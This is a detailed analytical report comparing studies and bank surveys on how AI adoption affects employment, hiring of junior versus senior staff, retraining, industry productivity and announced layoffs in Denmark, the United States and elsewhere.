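The best evidence that AI played a part is that exposed occupations were hit more than three times as hard as others at the same group of companies, which a general slowdown would not obviously cause. Large adopters, which did not slow down at all, shifted their staff in the same direction. AI probably reduced hiring for some kinds of work at these companies, but it is less certain that it accounts for the whole 11%.

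Another Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found no effect on earnings or hours, either for workers who used chatbots or at companies that adopted them. It links surveys of 25,000 workers in eleven highly exposed occupations to monthly records up to December 2024. The earlier end date explains part of the difference, but the gap in Bonin and colleagues' data was already around 6% by then. The choice of outcome may matter more, because workers can keep the same pay and hours while their employer stops replacing colleagues who leave.

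### American companies that spend heavily on AI

Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion for the United States in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*. Kharazian and Stevens work at Ramp, which processes corporate card and bill payments, and Simon works at the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. They linked the two companies' data for 21,559 businesses from January 2021 to February 2026. The employment figures come from online professional profiles and are less exact than payroll records, even though Revelio adjusts them for groups that use such profiles less.

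A company counts as an adopter if it spends at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row, and its adoption dates from the first of those months. The researchers sorted adopters by their AI spending per employee over the three months. The top third, which they call high-intensity adopters, averaged about $34 per employee a month, and the others averaged about $3. High-intensity adopters have 27 employees on average, so a typical one spent roughly $900 a month, which is heavy use only compared with the rest of the sample.

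The researchers compared each adopter with companies in the same spending group that had not yet adopted AI but later did. High-intensity adopters had 10.2% more staff on average over the first two years. Low-intensity adopters had 0.6% fewer, which is indistinguishable from no change. Entry-level employment rose by 12% at high-intensity adopters, which also added staff in sales, administration, engineering and customer service.

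Later adopters are a sensible comparison group because companies that never adopt AI are very different from those that do. In the year before adoption, the median high-intensity adopter grew by 8.9% and the median low-intensity adopter by 5.4%, while the median company that never adopted grew by 1.6%. About a third of adopters had venture capital, compared with a tenth of companies that never adopted. When the researchers used companies that never adopted as the comparison group, even low-intensity adopters seemed to gain 6.5%, but they were already pulling ahead in every month the researchers checked before adoption.

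Comparing early with late adopters does not remove the problem of timing, though. A start-up that has just raised money may hire engineers and buy AI tools in the same quarter. A similar start-up that raises money a year later will do both a year later, and until then it serves as the comparison. The first company will appear to have grown because of AI, when the new money paid for both the hiring and the AI. The data show some sign of this, since high-intensity adopters already differed significantly from the comparison group in three of the eleven months checked.

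The size of the effect also suggests that something besides AI is involved. The estimated gain rises from 2% after three months to 21% after a year and 57% after two years, although the last figure is very imprecise. For a company of 27 people, 57% means 15 additional employees, and software costing about $900 a month seems unlikely to be the main reason for hiring them.

The result is more convincing for the information sector, which includes software, internet and media companies. High-intensity adopters there gained 13.4%, with no sign of earlier differences. If AI makes software much cheaper to produce, a software company may well need more people to design and sell it. None of the estimates for other sectors differs reliably from zero, so the study offers little evidence that AI adds jobs in those sectors and no evidence that it removes them.

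Kharazian and colleagues tell readers to be sceptical of executives who blame layoffs on AI, but their data do not justify that scepticism about any particular company. Some adopters could have made large cuts despite the average gain. The estimates also exclude any month in which a company has fewer than five staff or spends less than $5,000 through Ramp, so businesses that collapse drop out of the data.

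Employee counts also miss freelancers. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Stevens found that companies that had relied heavily on online freelance marketplaces spent less on them after ChatGPT's release and adopted AI more intensively. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, they spent about three cents more on AI. A company could replace a freelance copywriter with AI while its headcount grew, and neither the Danish nor the American employment figures would show the lost work.

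### Senior and junior staff in 41 countries

*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (2026), by Chandar of Stanford University and Klein Teeselink of King's College London, uses 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records. The researchers classify a company as an adopter if its job advertisements describe work with generative AI, then compare the foreign affiliates of adopters with those of similar companies. This has an advantage over comparing whole companies, because an American parent's decision to adopt AI probably depends little on how many people its Brazilian subsidiary needs. The researchers also use a statistical instrument, a source of variation in adoption that should have no direct influence on hiring.

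Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that at adopters the number of senior employees rose by 6.7%, the number of junior employees fell by 3%, and junior employees' share of the workforce fell by 1.9 percentage points. These figures are almost certainly differences from the comparison affiliates, although the article describes them as changes over five years at companies using AI. Five years is the length of the data, from January 2021 to March 2026, not the time since adoption, as ChatGPT only appeared in November 2022.

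If every employee counts as either junior or senior, the three figures fit together when juniors make up about 29% of staff. Total employment then changes by

0.29 × (−3%) + 0.71 × 6.7% ≈ +4%.

The figures would also be consistent with juniors making up about 73% of staff, in which case total employment would hardly change. Chandar and Klein Teeselink call the evidence for overall growth only suggestive, and say the junior share fell mainly because senior employment grew. This result is milder than the headline numbers imply, and far from both the Danish loss and the American gain.

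Identifying adopters by mentions of AI in their job advertisements may over-represent growing companies, because a company that uses AI to avoid hiring altogether might never count as an adopter. Looking at foreign affiliates reduces this problem but may not eliminate it, since a multinational that is expanding at home may be expanding abroad too.

### Why the results differ

| | Bonin and colleagues | Kharazian and colleagues | Chandar and Klein Teeselink |
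|---|---|---|---|
| Where | Denmark | United States | 41 countries |
| Sign of adoption | answer to an official survey | payments to AI suppliers | job advertisements |
| Comparison group | companies without AI, each measured against its own path | later adopters, before they adopt | affiliates of comparable companies |
| Data end | late 2025 | February 2026 | March 2026 |
| Employment at adopters | −11%, all at small companies | +10% at high spenders, no change at others | senior staff +6.7%, junior staff −3% |

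The most important difference between the studies is how they deal with companies that were already growing. Growing companies seem to adopt AI sooner, which makes adoption look good for jobs. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* addresses this with a statistical instrument based on companies' procurement. It finds that adopting the coding assistant GitHub Copilot reduced technical hiring, and the researchers' checks suggest that budget cycles or general hiring freezes were not the cause.

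The Danish and American methods probably err in opposite directions. The Danish method records a company's return to normal as a loss if a growth spurt ends around the time it adopts AI, while the American method records the spurt as a gain if it begins around that time. The real effect on small companies could lie anywhere between the two estimates, including close to zero.

Neither company size nor intensity of use explains the contrast. The American high-intensity adopters are even smaller than many of the Danish companies that fell behind. Danish adopters include both light and heavy users, and in the American data light users neither grew nor shrank. If heavy users in Denmark added staff, as they did in America, then light users in Denmark must have fallen even further behind than the average, and the American study gives no reason to expect that.

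The country may matter, because Chandar and Klein Teeselink found somewhat deeper junior losses in richer and more digitised economies. Denmark, which has the highest rate of AI use in the EU, fits that description, but so does the United States. Using US payroll records up to June 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. They sorted workers by occupation, not by whether the employer uses AI, so their result is compatible with entry-level growth at the 1,664 high-intensity adopters, but it makes such growth unlikely to be typical of the country. Like the Danish researchers, they found no widespread job losses across the economy.

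Early evidence from American tax records is more favourable. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues linked these records to official company surveys from 2022 and 2023, and found that workers in occupations exposed to AI gained relative to others. Much of that period came before companies could do much with generative AI, so the finding is weak evidence about companies that adopted AI in 2025.

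Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* that French companies reporting intensive AI use did not differ significantly from others in total employment. Across the country, companies gave fewer permanent contracts to young people in occupations exposed to AI, but fewer contracts also ended. Lower hiring does not always shrink a workforce. If people stay longer because there are fewer openings elsewhere, a company has fewer vacancies to fill.

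Some findings of no effect may also reflect imprecise data. In a January 2026 working paper based on the accounts of more than 12,000 companies in the EU and the United States, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues found that AI adoption raised labour productivity by 4% without reducing employment. When Bonin and colleagues repeated their analysis with annual accounts instead of monthly wage records, the possible results ranged from an 8% loss to a 5% gain. Such data could easily miss a real loss of 6%, though the much larger sample used by Aldasoro and colleagues should narrow the range.

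The three main studies end within a few months of each other, so their periods cannot explain why they disagree. But all three mostly describe chatbots and early coding tools. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) suggests that AI agents affect hiring more. The researchers measured American companies' exposure to agents by how closely their share prices moved with weekly agent use. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure predicted 3.2% lower growth in job postings over nine months. Exposure to AI use in general did not predict growth in postings once the researchers accounted for agents. Share prices are a very indirect sign of what a company does with AI, and job postings don't directly measure employment. Still, the employment effects seen at companies that adopted AI in 2023 may not hold for companies adopting it now.

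### Comparison with Morgan Stanley's survey

The Danish study and Morgan Stanley's Wave 1 survey have nearly opposite results on company size. In the survey, the smallest companies reported a net job gain of 4%, while those with 501 to 1,000 employees reported a net loss of 15%. In Denmark, small adopters fell 15% behind, while large ones did not fall behind.

For small companies, both results could be correct because they measure different things. Suppose a company with 40 employees used to add three people a year and, after adopting AI, adds only one. Its director can truthfully report growth, because the survey doesn't count jobs that were never created. After three years the company has 43 employees instead of the 49 it would otherwise have had, which the Danish method records as a 12% shortfall. The American data on high-intensity adopters are also more favourable for small companies,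 in line with Morgan Stanley's result, and the United States was the only country in Wave 1 with a net job gain.

This explanation does not work for the larger companies. If AI had eliminated anything like 15% of their jobs in a year, employment at large Danish adopters should have fallen well below trend, and the multinationals in the 41-country study should not have shown signs of growth. Executives at large companies may have remembered the jobs that AI made unnecessary more readily than the ones they added, since large Danish adopters did move staff out of exposed occupations while keeping total employment on trend. The surveyed companies may also have cut jobs for reasons other than AI.

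The average Danish gap is about 4% a year, the same as the survey's net loss in Wave 1. The match is limited confirmation, because only the Danish figure includes jobs that companies never created. The same percentage in the survey therefore implies a larger effect on existing jobs.

The two sources agree better on how companies reduce their staff. Slightly more than half of the lost jobs in the survey were positions left unfilled after someone left, and in Denmark reduced hiring accounts for the whole gap. The Copilot study also found less hiring, but no increase in departures, at large companies. Reduced hiring is the most consistent finding in the studies that observed a negative effect, and it matters most to people starting their careers.

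The wage records give less support to Morgan Stanley's other finding, that companies said they had abolished 11% of jobs. If a fifth of staff leave in a normal year, dismissing another 11% would raise departures by more than half. The Danish register records every wage payment, so a rise of that size at adopters would be hard to miss, and there was none. Staff moving to other jobs within their companies may explain part of the difference. But even the number of jobs left unfilled looks high by Danish standards. With the same turnover, the average Danish adopter would have needed to leave only about one vacancy in five empty to account for its entire shortfall, compared with three in five at the surveyed companies.

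## Retraining, new roles and who is hired

Companies in Wave 1 retrained 27% of their employees within twelve months, a larger share than they cut or hired. Most of this training was probably short and went to people who stayed in the same job. Companies cut the most jobs among beginners but mainly retrained people with two to ten years' experience. Companies in Wave 2 also wanted to hire people with two to ten years' experience. New occupations created by AI are still rare, and most seem to suit people who already earn well.

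### What counts as retraining

In its February summary, Morgan Stanley does not define retraining or say how long it lasted, so it could mean anything from an hour's introduction to a chatbot to a year in which a cashier becomes an electrician. Morgan Stanley also does not explicitly attribute the training to AI, so the 27% may include courses that companies would have run anyway, for example on a new till system. Its results by experience combine retraining with redeployment, so a clerk who took a course and kept the same job could count the same as one who moved to another department.

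*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey, uses more precise terms. *Reskilling* means learning the new skills required for a different occupation, or for substantially different work in the same one. *Upskilling* means developing more advanced skills, either to progress in an occupation or to move into another. An hour spent with a chatbot barely meets either definition, but an executive could reasonably count it as retraining.

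The survey's numbers suggest most of the training was short. A company with 1,000 employees that matches the Wave 1 average retrains 270 of them. If each attends a one-day course, the training takes up about 0.1% of the company's working time that year. If each trains full-time for six months, it takes up 13.5%. The company would then produce less than before despite an 11.5% productivity gain, so few of the 270 can have trained for a new occupation.

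Companies in the New York region also describe mostly light training. According to Liberty Street Economics, most want to help employees do their current jobs better rather than prepare them for new ones. They teach people to use chatbots and AI assistants, write better prompts and automate routine tasks. Many also teach staff to check AI's output and protect confidential data. Some hold formal workshops or bring in consultants, while others rely on informal sessions where colleagues share what they have learned.

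Just over a third of the service companies that use AI in that region retrained workers because of it, as did more than a fifth of the manufacturers. These are shares of companies, whereas Morgan Stanley's 27% is a share of employees. A rough conversion is possible for services, where the median AI-using company has 17% of its staff working with AI. If the companies that retrain taught only those people, the share of all employees who received training would be

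0.35 × 17% ≈ 6%.

To reach 27%, these companies would have had to retrain about three in four of their employees. The gap between the two surveys is probably smaller than this suggests, because the New York question covered only six months and companies that retrain staff probably have more AI users than the median. The 27% figure is still high, but it is plausible if it includes brief sessions for whole departments.

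Demand for AI courses is growing. Lichtenberg reports that Coursera, which sells online courses, had 15 enrolments a minute in AI courses in 2025, up from 8 a year earlier. That comes to almost 8 million enrolments a year, but one person can enrol in several courses, and many people never finish the ones they start.

### Cuts and hiring by experience

In Wave 1, companies eliminated or left unfilled the most jobs among early-career employees, whom Morgan Stanley describes as people with no previous experience. Across sectors and regions, employees with two to ten years' experience were the most likely to receive retraining or move to other work.

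The British result is slightly different. Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication for insurers, reports that British employers in the survey were most likely to cut early-career jobs requiring two to five years' experience. Britain may differ from the other countries, or the bank may use "early-career" for a wider group than its summary suggests. Wave 2 makes the second explanation more likely, because Pound Sterling Live reports that employees with less than ten years' experience were the most exposed in that wave.

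| Result | Years of experience |
|---|---|
| Most jobs lost, Wave 1 | none |
| Most likely to lose jobs in Britain, Wave 1 | 2–5 |
| Most often retrained or redeployed, Wave 1 | 2–10 |
| Most exposed to job losses, Wave 2 | under 10 |
| Most attractive hires for the next year, Wave 2 | 2–10 |

Complete beginners probably could not account for most of the losses. If a tenth of the staff at a company with 1,000 employees are in their first job, that is 100 people. The average Wave 1 company of that size lost 230 jobs, so even if every beginner's job had disappeared, more than half of the lost jobs would have belonged to people with some experience. Supermarkets have a higher share of beginners than most other employers, but Morgan Stanley's statement that the cuts "affect mostly entry-level employees" makes more sense if "entry-level" includes people who have worked for several years.

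Pound Sterling Live reports that companies increasingly want mid-level staff who can supervise AI systems or integrate them into existing work. This preference is reasonable because someone who has worked in accounts for five years will often notice when an AI system has booked an invoice wrongly, while a beginner may not. Beginners also tend to do the routine work that AI handles best.

The results for graduates are hard to interpret because Pound Sterling Live describes graduate hiring in Wave 2 as "relatively resilient at around 40%" without explaining what the 40% is a share of. It could be the share of companies that plan to hire graduates, which would mean most don't, or the share of planned hires who are graduates, which would be a very good result for them. In either case, we can't tell whether graduate hiring has held up without a figure for an earlier year.

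The Wave 2 answers about the next year are also plans, and plans involving AI have so far been a poor guide to what organisations do. In McKinsey's survey, fewer than half as many organisations reported AI-related job cuts as had expected them a year earlier.

Other evidence suggests that beginners are having a harder time. McKinsey's *How AI is—and isn’t—changing the future of work* cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of organisations said generative AI was reducing their need for entry-level roles, although a company can need fewer beginners without cutting any yet. Employment records from 41 countries show fewer junior and more senior staff at companies that adopted AI. Gioino's *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022 are ending up* (2026) reports that entry-level hiring in fields with high AI exposure dried up after ChatGPT's release, and that graduates who had studied for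 those fields took lower-paid work in shops and restaurants.

Morgan Stanley's April review found a similar but less certain pattern in American unemployment data. Since 2023, unemployment among 22- to 27-year-olds has risen most in occupations with high AI exposure, such as analyst, accountant and judicial clerk. Morgan Stanley also notes that law firms still hire many junior associates, even though AI now does much of the drafting and research that people expected junior lawyers to lose.

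If companies hire fewer beginners, they will eventually have fewer of the mid-level people they want. Suppose a company that hires ten beginners a year, all of whom stay, has 80 employees with two to ten years' experience. If it cuts hiring to five beginners a year, that group stays at 80 for two years, then shrinks by five a year until it reaches 40. The company can fill the gap by recruiting from competitors, unless they have also cut back on beginners. A survey of the past twelve months would not show this problem.

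### New roles that exist and new roles that the bank expects

Morgan Stanley has named many jobs that it expects AI to create. Lichtenberg lists them by industry:

- companies in general: chief AI officers, who guide the use of AI across departments, and AI governance staff, who deal with data rules, internal policy and information security
- technology: people who combine the work of a product manager and an engineer, and build prototypes by describing them to an AI coding tool
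- consumer goods: AI personalisation strategists and AI supply-chain analysts
- industry: smart grid analysts and predictive maintenance engineers, who use data from machines to repair them before they fail
- health care: computational geneticists and specialists who oversee AI diagnosis

These roles are predictions by the bank's analysts, not jobs that survey respondents said they had filled, though Morgan Stanley noted in September 2025 that companies were already creating the position of chief AI officer. Some of the other titles are not very new; manufacturers, for example, employed predictive maintenance engineers before ChatGPT existed.

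The listed roles also cannot account for much of the hiring in the surveys, since a company needs only one chief AI officer and, unless it is very large, a small governance team. Morgan Stanley's summary gives no job titles for the people hired, but many of them probably do familiar jobs, such as programming or sales.

There is some evidence of actual hiring elsewhere. Liberty Street Economics reported that 13% of AI-using service companies in the New York region had hired more people because of AI, to help them use it. At a Morgan Stanley technology conference in March 2026, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reported a shortage of thousands of skilled workers to build data centres. Electricians and construction workers are in demand because of AI, but most of them work for companies outside the sectors Morgan Stanley surveyed, so neither wave of its survey would count many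 of these jobs.

Supervising AI agents may become a more common job in the surveyed sectors. C.H. Robinson, a freight company, told the conference that its employees would in future manage the procedures and background information that AI agents need, instead of running operations directly. This is also a prediction, but if it is correct, existing employees will do much of this work, and it will appear in a survey as retraining or redeployment.

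A September 2026 analysis by Morgan Stanley's own economist Heather Berger is the best check on the bank's optimism. According to InternetUA, it found that there are still too few AI-related jobs to draw firm conclusions. Most are for people with high incomes and experience in the fields that AI affects most, so an experienced data analyst could move into one more easily than a supermarket cashier could. InternetUA gives no numbers, so it is unclear how much these jobs favor such people.

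Berger nevertheless expects well-paid city dwellers with degrees to gain overall, because companies have a reason to pay experienced employees more if AI makes them more productive. Her observed findings are much more modest than this forecast.

### Whether the people who lose jobs get the new ones

Morgan Stanley's chief economist, Seth Carpenter, expects new roles inside companies to give some displaced workers somewhere else to go. The survey's net job change cannot show how often this happens. Two companies with 1,000 employees each can report the same average Wave 1 figures and treat their staff very differently, provided that their executives count every new position as a hire:

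| | Everyone whose job disappears gets a new one | Nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs abolished | 110 | 110 |
| Jobs left unfilled | 120 | 120 |
| New positions | 180 | 180 |
| Filled by staff whose jobs disappeared | 110 | 0 |
| Filled from outside | 70 | 180 |
| People dismissed | 0 | 110 |
| Employees at the end of the year | 950 | 950 |

The retraining figure does not settle the question either. The first company has to retrain many of the 110 people it moves, but the second can reach the same 27% by giving short courses to employees whose jobs were never at risk.

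A small net change in a company's workforce can include much larger job cuts. Lichtenberg reports that the software company Snowflake cut about 200 positions in one quarter because of AI-driven efficiencies, yet added a net 37 workers.

The results by experience level suggest that the people who lose out are often not the ones who benefit. Beginners lost the most jobs in Wave 1, while companies concentrated their retraining on people with more experience. Beginners also don't qualify for jobs that require at least two years' experience. The evidence is less clear for people with two to ten years' experience, who in Wave 2 were both exposed to cuts and the most attractive hires. Companies may have replaced some of them with equally experienced people who had better AI skills, or moved them to new work. Only data that follow individual employees could show which was more common.

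A poll of workers gives some idea of how the two groups overlap. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon describes it in Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026). He commissioned the polling company YouGov to question 1,250 employed Americans in July and August 2026 about what had happened to them since 2023:

- about 3% had lost a job because of AI
- about 6% had found a job that did not exist before AI
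- about 9% had received a promotion or advancement that they believed was related to AI

In the poll, twice as many people had found an AI-created job as had lost a job to AI, so at least half of the people in those new jobs had not lost one to AI. Promotions were the most common change, and they mostly help people who already have a secure job.

The poll probably understates job losses, because it included only people with jobs and so missed anyone who had lost one to AI and not found another. The official unemployment rate was 4.1% at the time, so even if every unemployed person had lost a job to AI, the total would be about 7% of the labour force over three and a half years. American companies in Wave 1 reported losing 17% of their jobs in one year. The two figures are not directly comparable, since workers can't report vacancies that companies left unfilled, and many work for employers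 that hardly use AI. But the poll doesn't support the idea that losses on that scale are typical.

The 6% figure for workers in AI-created jobs is probably too high. It would amount to nearly 10 million Americans, which is hard to reconcile with Berger's finding that such jobs are still few. The question gave AI data labellers and AI compliance specialists as examples, but some respondents may have counted any new job that involves AI. Dixon also cautions that workers often cannot know whether AI caused a change in their careers.

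Ramírez and colleagues estimate how hard such moves could become over the next decade. In their main scenario, automation reduces American demand for labour by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs by 2035, while growth elsewhere creates demand for more than 40 million. About 11 million workers would still have to change occupation, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. These numbers come from a model, and part of the expected growth is in jobs that the researchers say nobody can yet imagine.

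They judge each possible move by the demand for the new occupation, the skills it shares with the old one, the pay, and the time it takes to earn any legally required credentials. About one in seven of the workers who have to move, or roughly 1.6 million of the 11 million, would have a *direct* path to a growing occupation, with little or no retraining and no loss of pay. Around 4 million would have a *winding* path and would need to learn more or accept lower pay. The rest, almost half, would face an *unpaved* path, with large gaps in skills, lower wages or additional credentials to earn.

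Low-paid workers would have the most difficulty. More than 70% of shrinking employment is in the bottom two fifths of the wage scale, mainly in office support, retail and transportation, while about 60% of growing employment is in the top two fifths. Gioino (2026), in *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says*, reports that lower-wage workers are 7.6 times as likely as better-paid ones to need to change occupation. Berger, by contrast, considers well-paid graduates particularly exposed to AI. Both can be right, because AI can take over many of a lawyer's tasks without reducing the number of lawyers, and the McKinsey researchers also include other kinds of automation.

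Most of the 11 million would have to enter a completely different field, about 770,000 people a year. Gioino notes that this is 3.6 times the historical average, but that about 788,000 workers a year made similar moves between 2019 and 2022 without lasting damage. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because during much of the recovery from the pandemic employers were short of staff and many people changed jobs by choice, which is easier than looking for work after a dismissal. The new moves would also have to continue for a decade.

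Short courses on chatbots would do little for most of these workers, since about 85% of the growing jobs require a credential and about 76% require working on site. An employer can drop a degree requirement that is only a preference, but a hospital cannot let a former receptionist work as a nurse without a licence.

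## Industry statistics and announced layoffs

Morgan Stanley's surveys found fewer jobs and higher productivity, but official American statistics show that combination in only a few industries, such as software and data processing. The national job market was still fairly healthy in November 2026, with unemployment at 4.0%. Employers had blamed AI for about 214,000 announced job cuts since 2023, a small number in a country with some 160 million employees. AI did not necessarily take over the work in every case.

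### Output per worker in 64 American industries

On 6 November 2026, Morgan Stanley's US economists published an analysis based on government statistics instead of executives' answers:

1. They took 64 industries and divided each one's output by its number of employees.
2. They sorted the industries by AI exposure, using an academic index of how much AI affects the occupations in each industry. Twelve industries came out as highly exposed.
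3. They calculated how much each exposure group contributed to the growth of output per employee in the whole economy.

The Chinese news agency Cailianshe summarised the results in 东方财富网's *海外研选日报1109* (2026), a daily digest of bank research. Output per employee rose by 2.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, twice the average of the past twenty years. The 12 highly exposed industries contributed 2.0 percentage points of that growth, or 83%, and the other 52 contributed 0.4 points.

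The gains are less concentrated than the number of industries suggests, because the 12 industries are large. Their output per employee grew by 6.8%, so they must make up about 29% of output to contribute 2.0 points. But output per employee grew by only 0.8% in industries with medium exposure and fell by 0.7% in those with low exposure.

The highly exposed industries' share of growth has also risen over time. It was 58% in the year to mid-2025, when they contributed 1.4 points of growth and the other industries contributed 1.0.

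The job losses are new. In the bank's previous edition, from April, employment trends were similar in all three groups, according to *The uncomfortable truth about AI and the American worker* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The economists warned then that this might change as more companies adopted AI. By November, about half of the 12 industries were losing jobs.

The industries differ a great deal, as the figures in the digest and in 中金在线's *美国约83%的生产率增长来自12个高AI暴露行业 其余52个行业增长乏力甚至萎缩* (2026), another Cailianshe article, show:

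| Industry | Output per employee, one-year change | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing and internet publishing | +27.0% | falling faster than before |
| Securities and investment | +17.6% | rising |
| Publishing, including software | about +9% | falling faster than before |
| Computer manufacturing | −1.1% | rising faster than before |
| Legal services | −1.8% | rising |

Only data processing and software clearly match the survey, producing more with fewer people. Securities firms hired while their productivity rose sharply, and law firms added staff without producing more. According to Sina, Morgan Stanley considers the job losses a local rather than national problem, and only a minor reason for the productivity growth.

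The same statistics cast doubt on the productivity gains that executives reported in Wave 1, which covered sectors including supermarkets and transportation. American companies in that wave said AI had raised their productivity by 10.8%, but output per employee fell by 11.4% in trucking and 11.8% in general merchandise retail, and rose by only 0.3% in hospitals. The comparison is rough because the statistics include companies without AI and cover a slightly later period. Still, if companies whose productivity rose by 10.8% produced a fifth of trucking output, productivity at the others must have fallen by about 17%. It seems more likely that many executives were thinking of particular tasks or guessed too high.

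### Other explanations for the industry pattern

Much of the productivity growth comes from selling AI rather than using it. Suppose a company with 100 employees rents out 10,000 servers, then adds another 2,700 without hiring anyone. Its output per employee rises by 27%, although nobody works differently. Economists call this increase in equipment per worker *capital deepening*. Morgan Stanley considers it the main explanation for the productivity figures.

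Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, agrees. According to 中金在线, he points out that output per hour has been growing while total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment cannot explain, has stagnated. If AI had made existing workers and equipment much more productive, total factor productivity should have risen too.

Another weakness of the bank's measure is that it counts employees, not hours. If people work longer days, output per employee rises even if they get no more done in an hour. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, cites a finding by the workplace analytics company ActivTrak that AI users work 90 minutes more a day than other employees. Busy people may be more likely to use AI, but the finding is still a reason to be careful with per-employee figures.

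Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) calculates that output in the American information sector, which includes software, telecoms and data processing, rose by 35% between late 2022 and mid-2026, while employment fell by 10%. Output per job therefore rose by half, mostly because output grew. Capital deepening does not explain why software companies employ fewer people, since buying servers does not make programmers redundant. The main explanation other than AI is that these companies hired too many people during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap.

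The article also cites an analysis by John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times, who notes that the turning point came in 2022, when interest rates rose. ChatGPT did not appear until the end of that year, so AI cannot have started the decline. But job losses in software and data processing were still accelerating in 2026, and over-hiring from 2021 becomes a less convincing explanation each year.

Burn-Murdoch also found that productivity has barely risen in Britain, Canada or continental Europe. This is hard to reconcile with Wave 2, in which British companies reported the largest productivity gain. Adopters may be too few to affect the national figure, or their executives may have overestimated the gain.

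Morgan Stanley thinks private education, another shrinking industry, may be losing jobs because of tighter federal regulation and a falling number of young people. The two Chinese summaries differ on banks and mortgage lenders. Sina reports that Morgan Stanley considers AI a probable cause of their job losses, while 东方财富网 mentions that the weak housing market could be responsible. Both could be true, since a lender with fewer mortgage applications has a good reason to automate the remaining work.

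According to Allwork.Space (2026), Morgan Stanley's August analysis found that the unemployment rate in AI-exposed industries was about half a percentage point higher than normal, after accounting for the wider economy. The researchers warned that tariffs, interest rates, immigration policy and the aftermath of the pandemic make AI's share hard to isolate. Bonin and colleagues could separate adopters from other companies in Denmark, and found that adoption accounted for only about a quarter of the job losses in exposed industries.

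Goldman Sachs found a similar pattern in American data. Outside manufacturing, industries that use AI more have weaker employment growth and higher unemployment, and both relationships are statistically significant. Actual use is slightly better evidence than exposure, which measures only whether companies could use AI. But software companies use AI more than most and also hired heavily in 2021, so the correlation could reflect either AI's effect on jobs or a correction after that hiring.

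*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found no detectable effect on employment after 2023 in the occupations where AI is most useful. Real wages in these occupations grew more slowly than in others, however, especially for low-paid workers. The study compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using records of what people do with the chatbot Claude to identify where AI is most useful. If its findings are right, AI could hurt workers without reducing the number of jobs. The study could also have ended too early to detect job losses, since Morgan Stanley found them in data from 2026.

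### The national job market

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate fell to 4%. Both can fall in the same month because they come from separate surveys, one of employers and one of households. The monthly job figure has a margin of error of more than 100,000, so a fall of 6,000 means only that hiring had roughly stalled.

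The government also lowered its job figures for September and October by a combined 78,000, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Even after that revision, the national data show little sign of losses of 4% or 5% a year. But such losses at a small group of companies would hardly be visible in national data, and the American companies in Wave 1 reported a net gain.

AI also creates jobs in construction. Goldman estimates that the kinds of construction data centres require employ 319,000 more people than they would have if they had followed the broader construction trend since 2022. Most of this work ends once the buildings are finished. Using a model, Goldman estimated the loss in industries affected by AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. At that rate, the losses would take about two and a half years to match the jobs added in construction.

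As long as companies keep building data centres, the construction jobs can hide job losses among office workers in national totals. If a customer service agent is laid off and an electrician finds work at a building site in Louisiana, total employment stays the same.

### Why wider job losses may wait for a recession

Goldman economist Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace up to 9% of American workers, or about 15 million people, over a decade, and slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3%. These figures assume that AI eventually raises productivity by 15%. His displacement estimate in 2025 was 6% to 7%, with a range from 3% to 14%, so the number is very uncertain. Displaced workers can find other jobs, and in June Briggs still said they would move to new positions.

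Briggs studied how earlier technologies replaced workers and found that most of the job losses occurred in recessions (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy grew, but it dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020 and never fully recovered.

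Briggs also examined 25 occupations that technology had disrupted. For each percentage point by which national unemployment rose, employment in these occupations fell by an additional 4% over five years. The recession that began in December 2007 raised unemployment from about 5% to 10%, so such an occupation would lose an extra 20% of its jobs in a similar recession.

The usual explanation is that companies put off painful reorganisations while business is good. A manager whose sales are growing can give some tasks to software and move people to other work. When sales fall, the manager has to cut costs and looks first at jobs that software can already do. Once the economy recovers, the company has no reason to bring those jobs back.

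In Briggs's account, companies use AI to cut jobs when they have an economic reason to. This would fit two of the worst results in Wave 1, those of British companies in a weak labour market and of European carmakers with weak sales. On that account, whether AI or the economy caused these losses is partly the wrong question.

His theory is based on only a few recessions, one of which began with a pandemic. AI is also cheaper to introduce than factory machinery, so companies may have less reason to wait. But if the pattern holds, the low American unemployment rate of 2026 is weak evidence of how many jobs AI will eventually eliminate.

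### How layoffs "due to AI" are counted

The best-known count of announced layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that American employers announce and sorts them by the reason employers give. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives a total of 75,321 announced cuts for November 2026, up 71% from October. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) reports that employers attributed 20,992 of them to AI. Together with the earlier figures that Lichtenberg cites, this gives the following picture:

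| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | about 55,000 | 5% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 3% |
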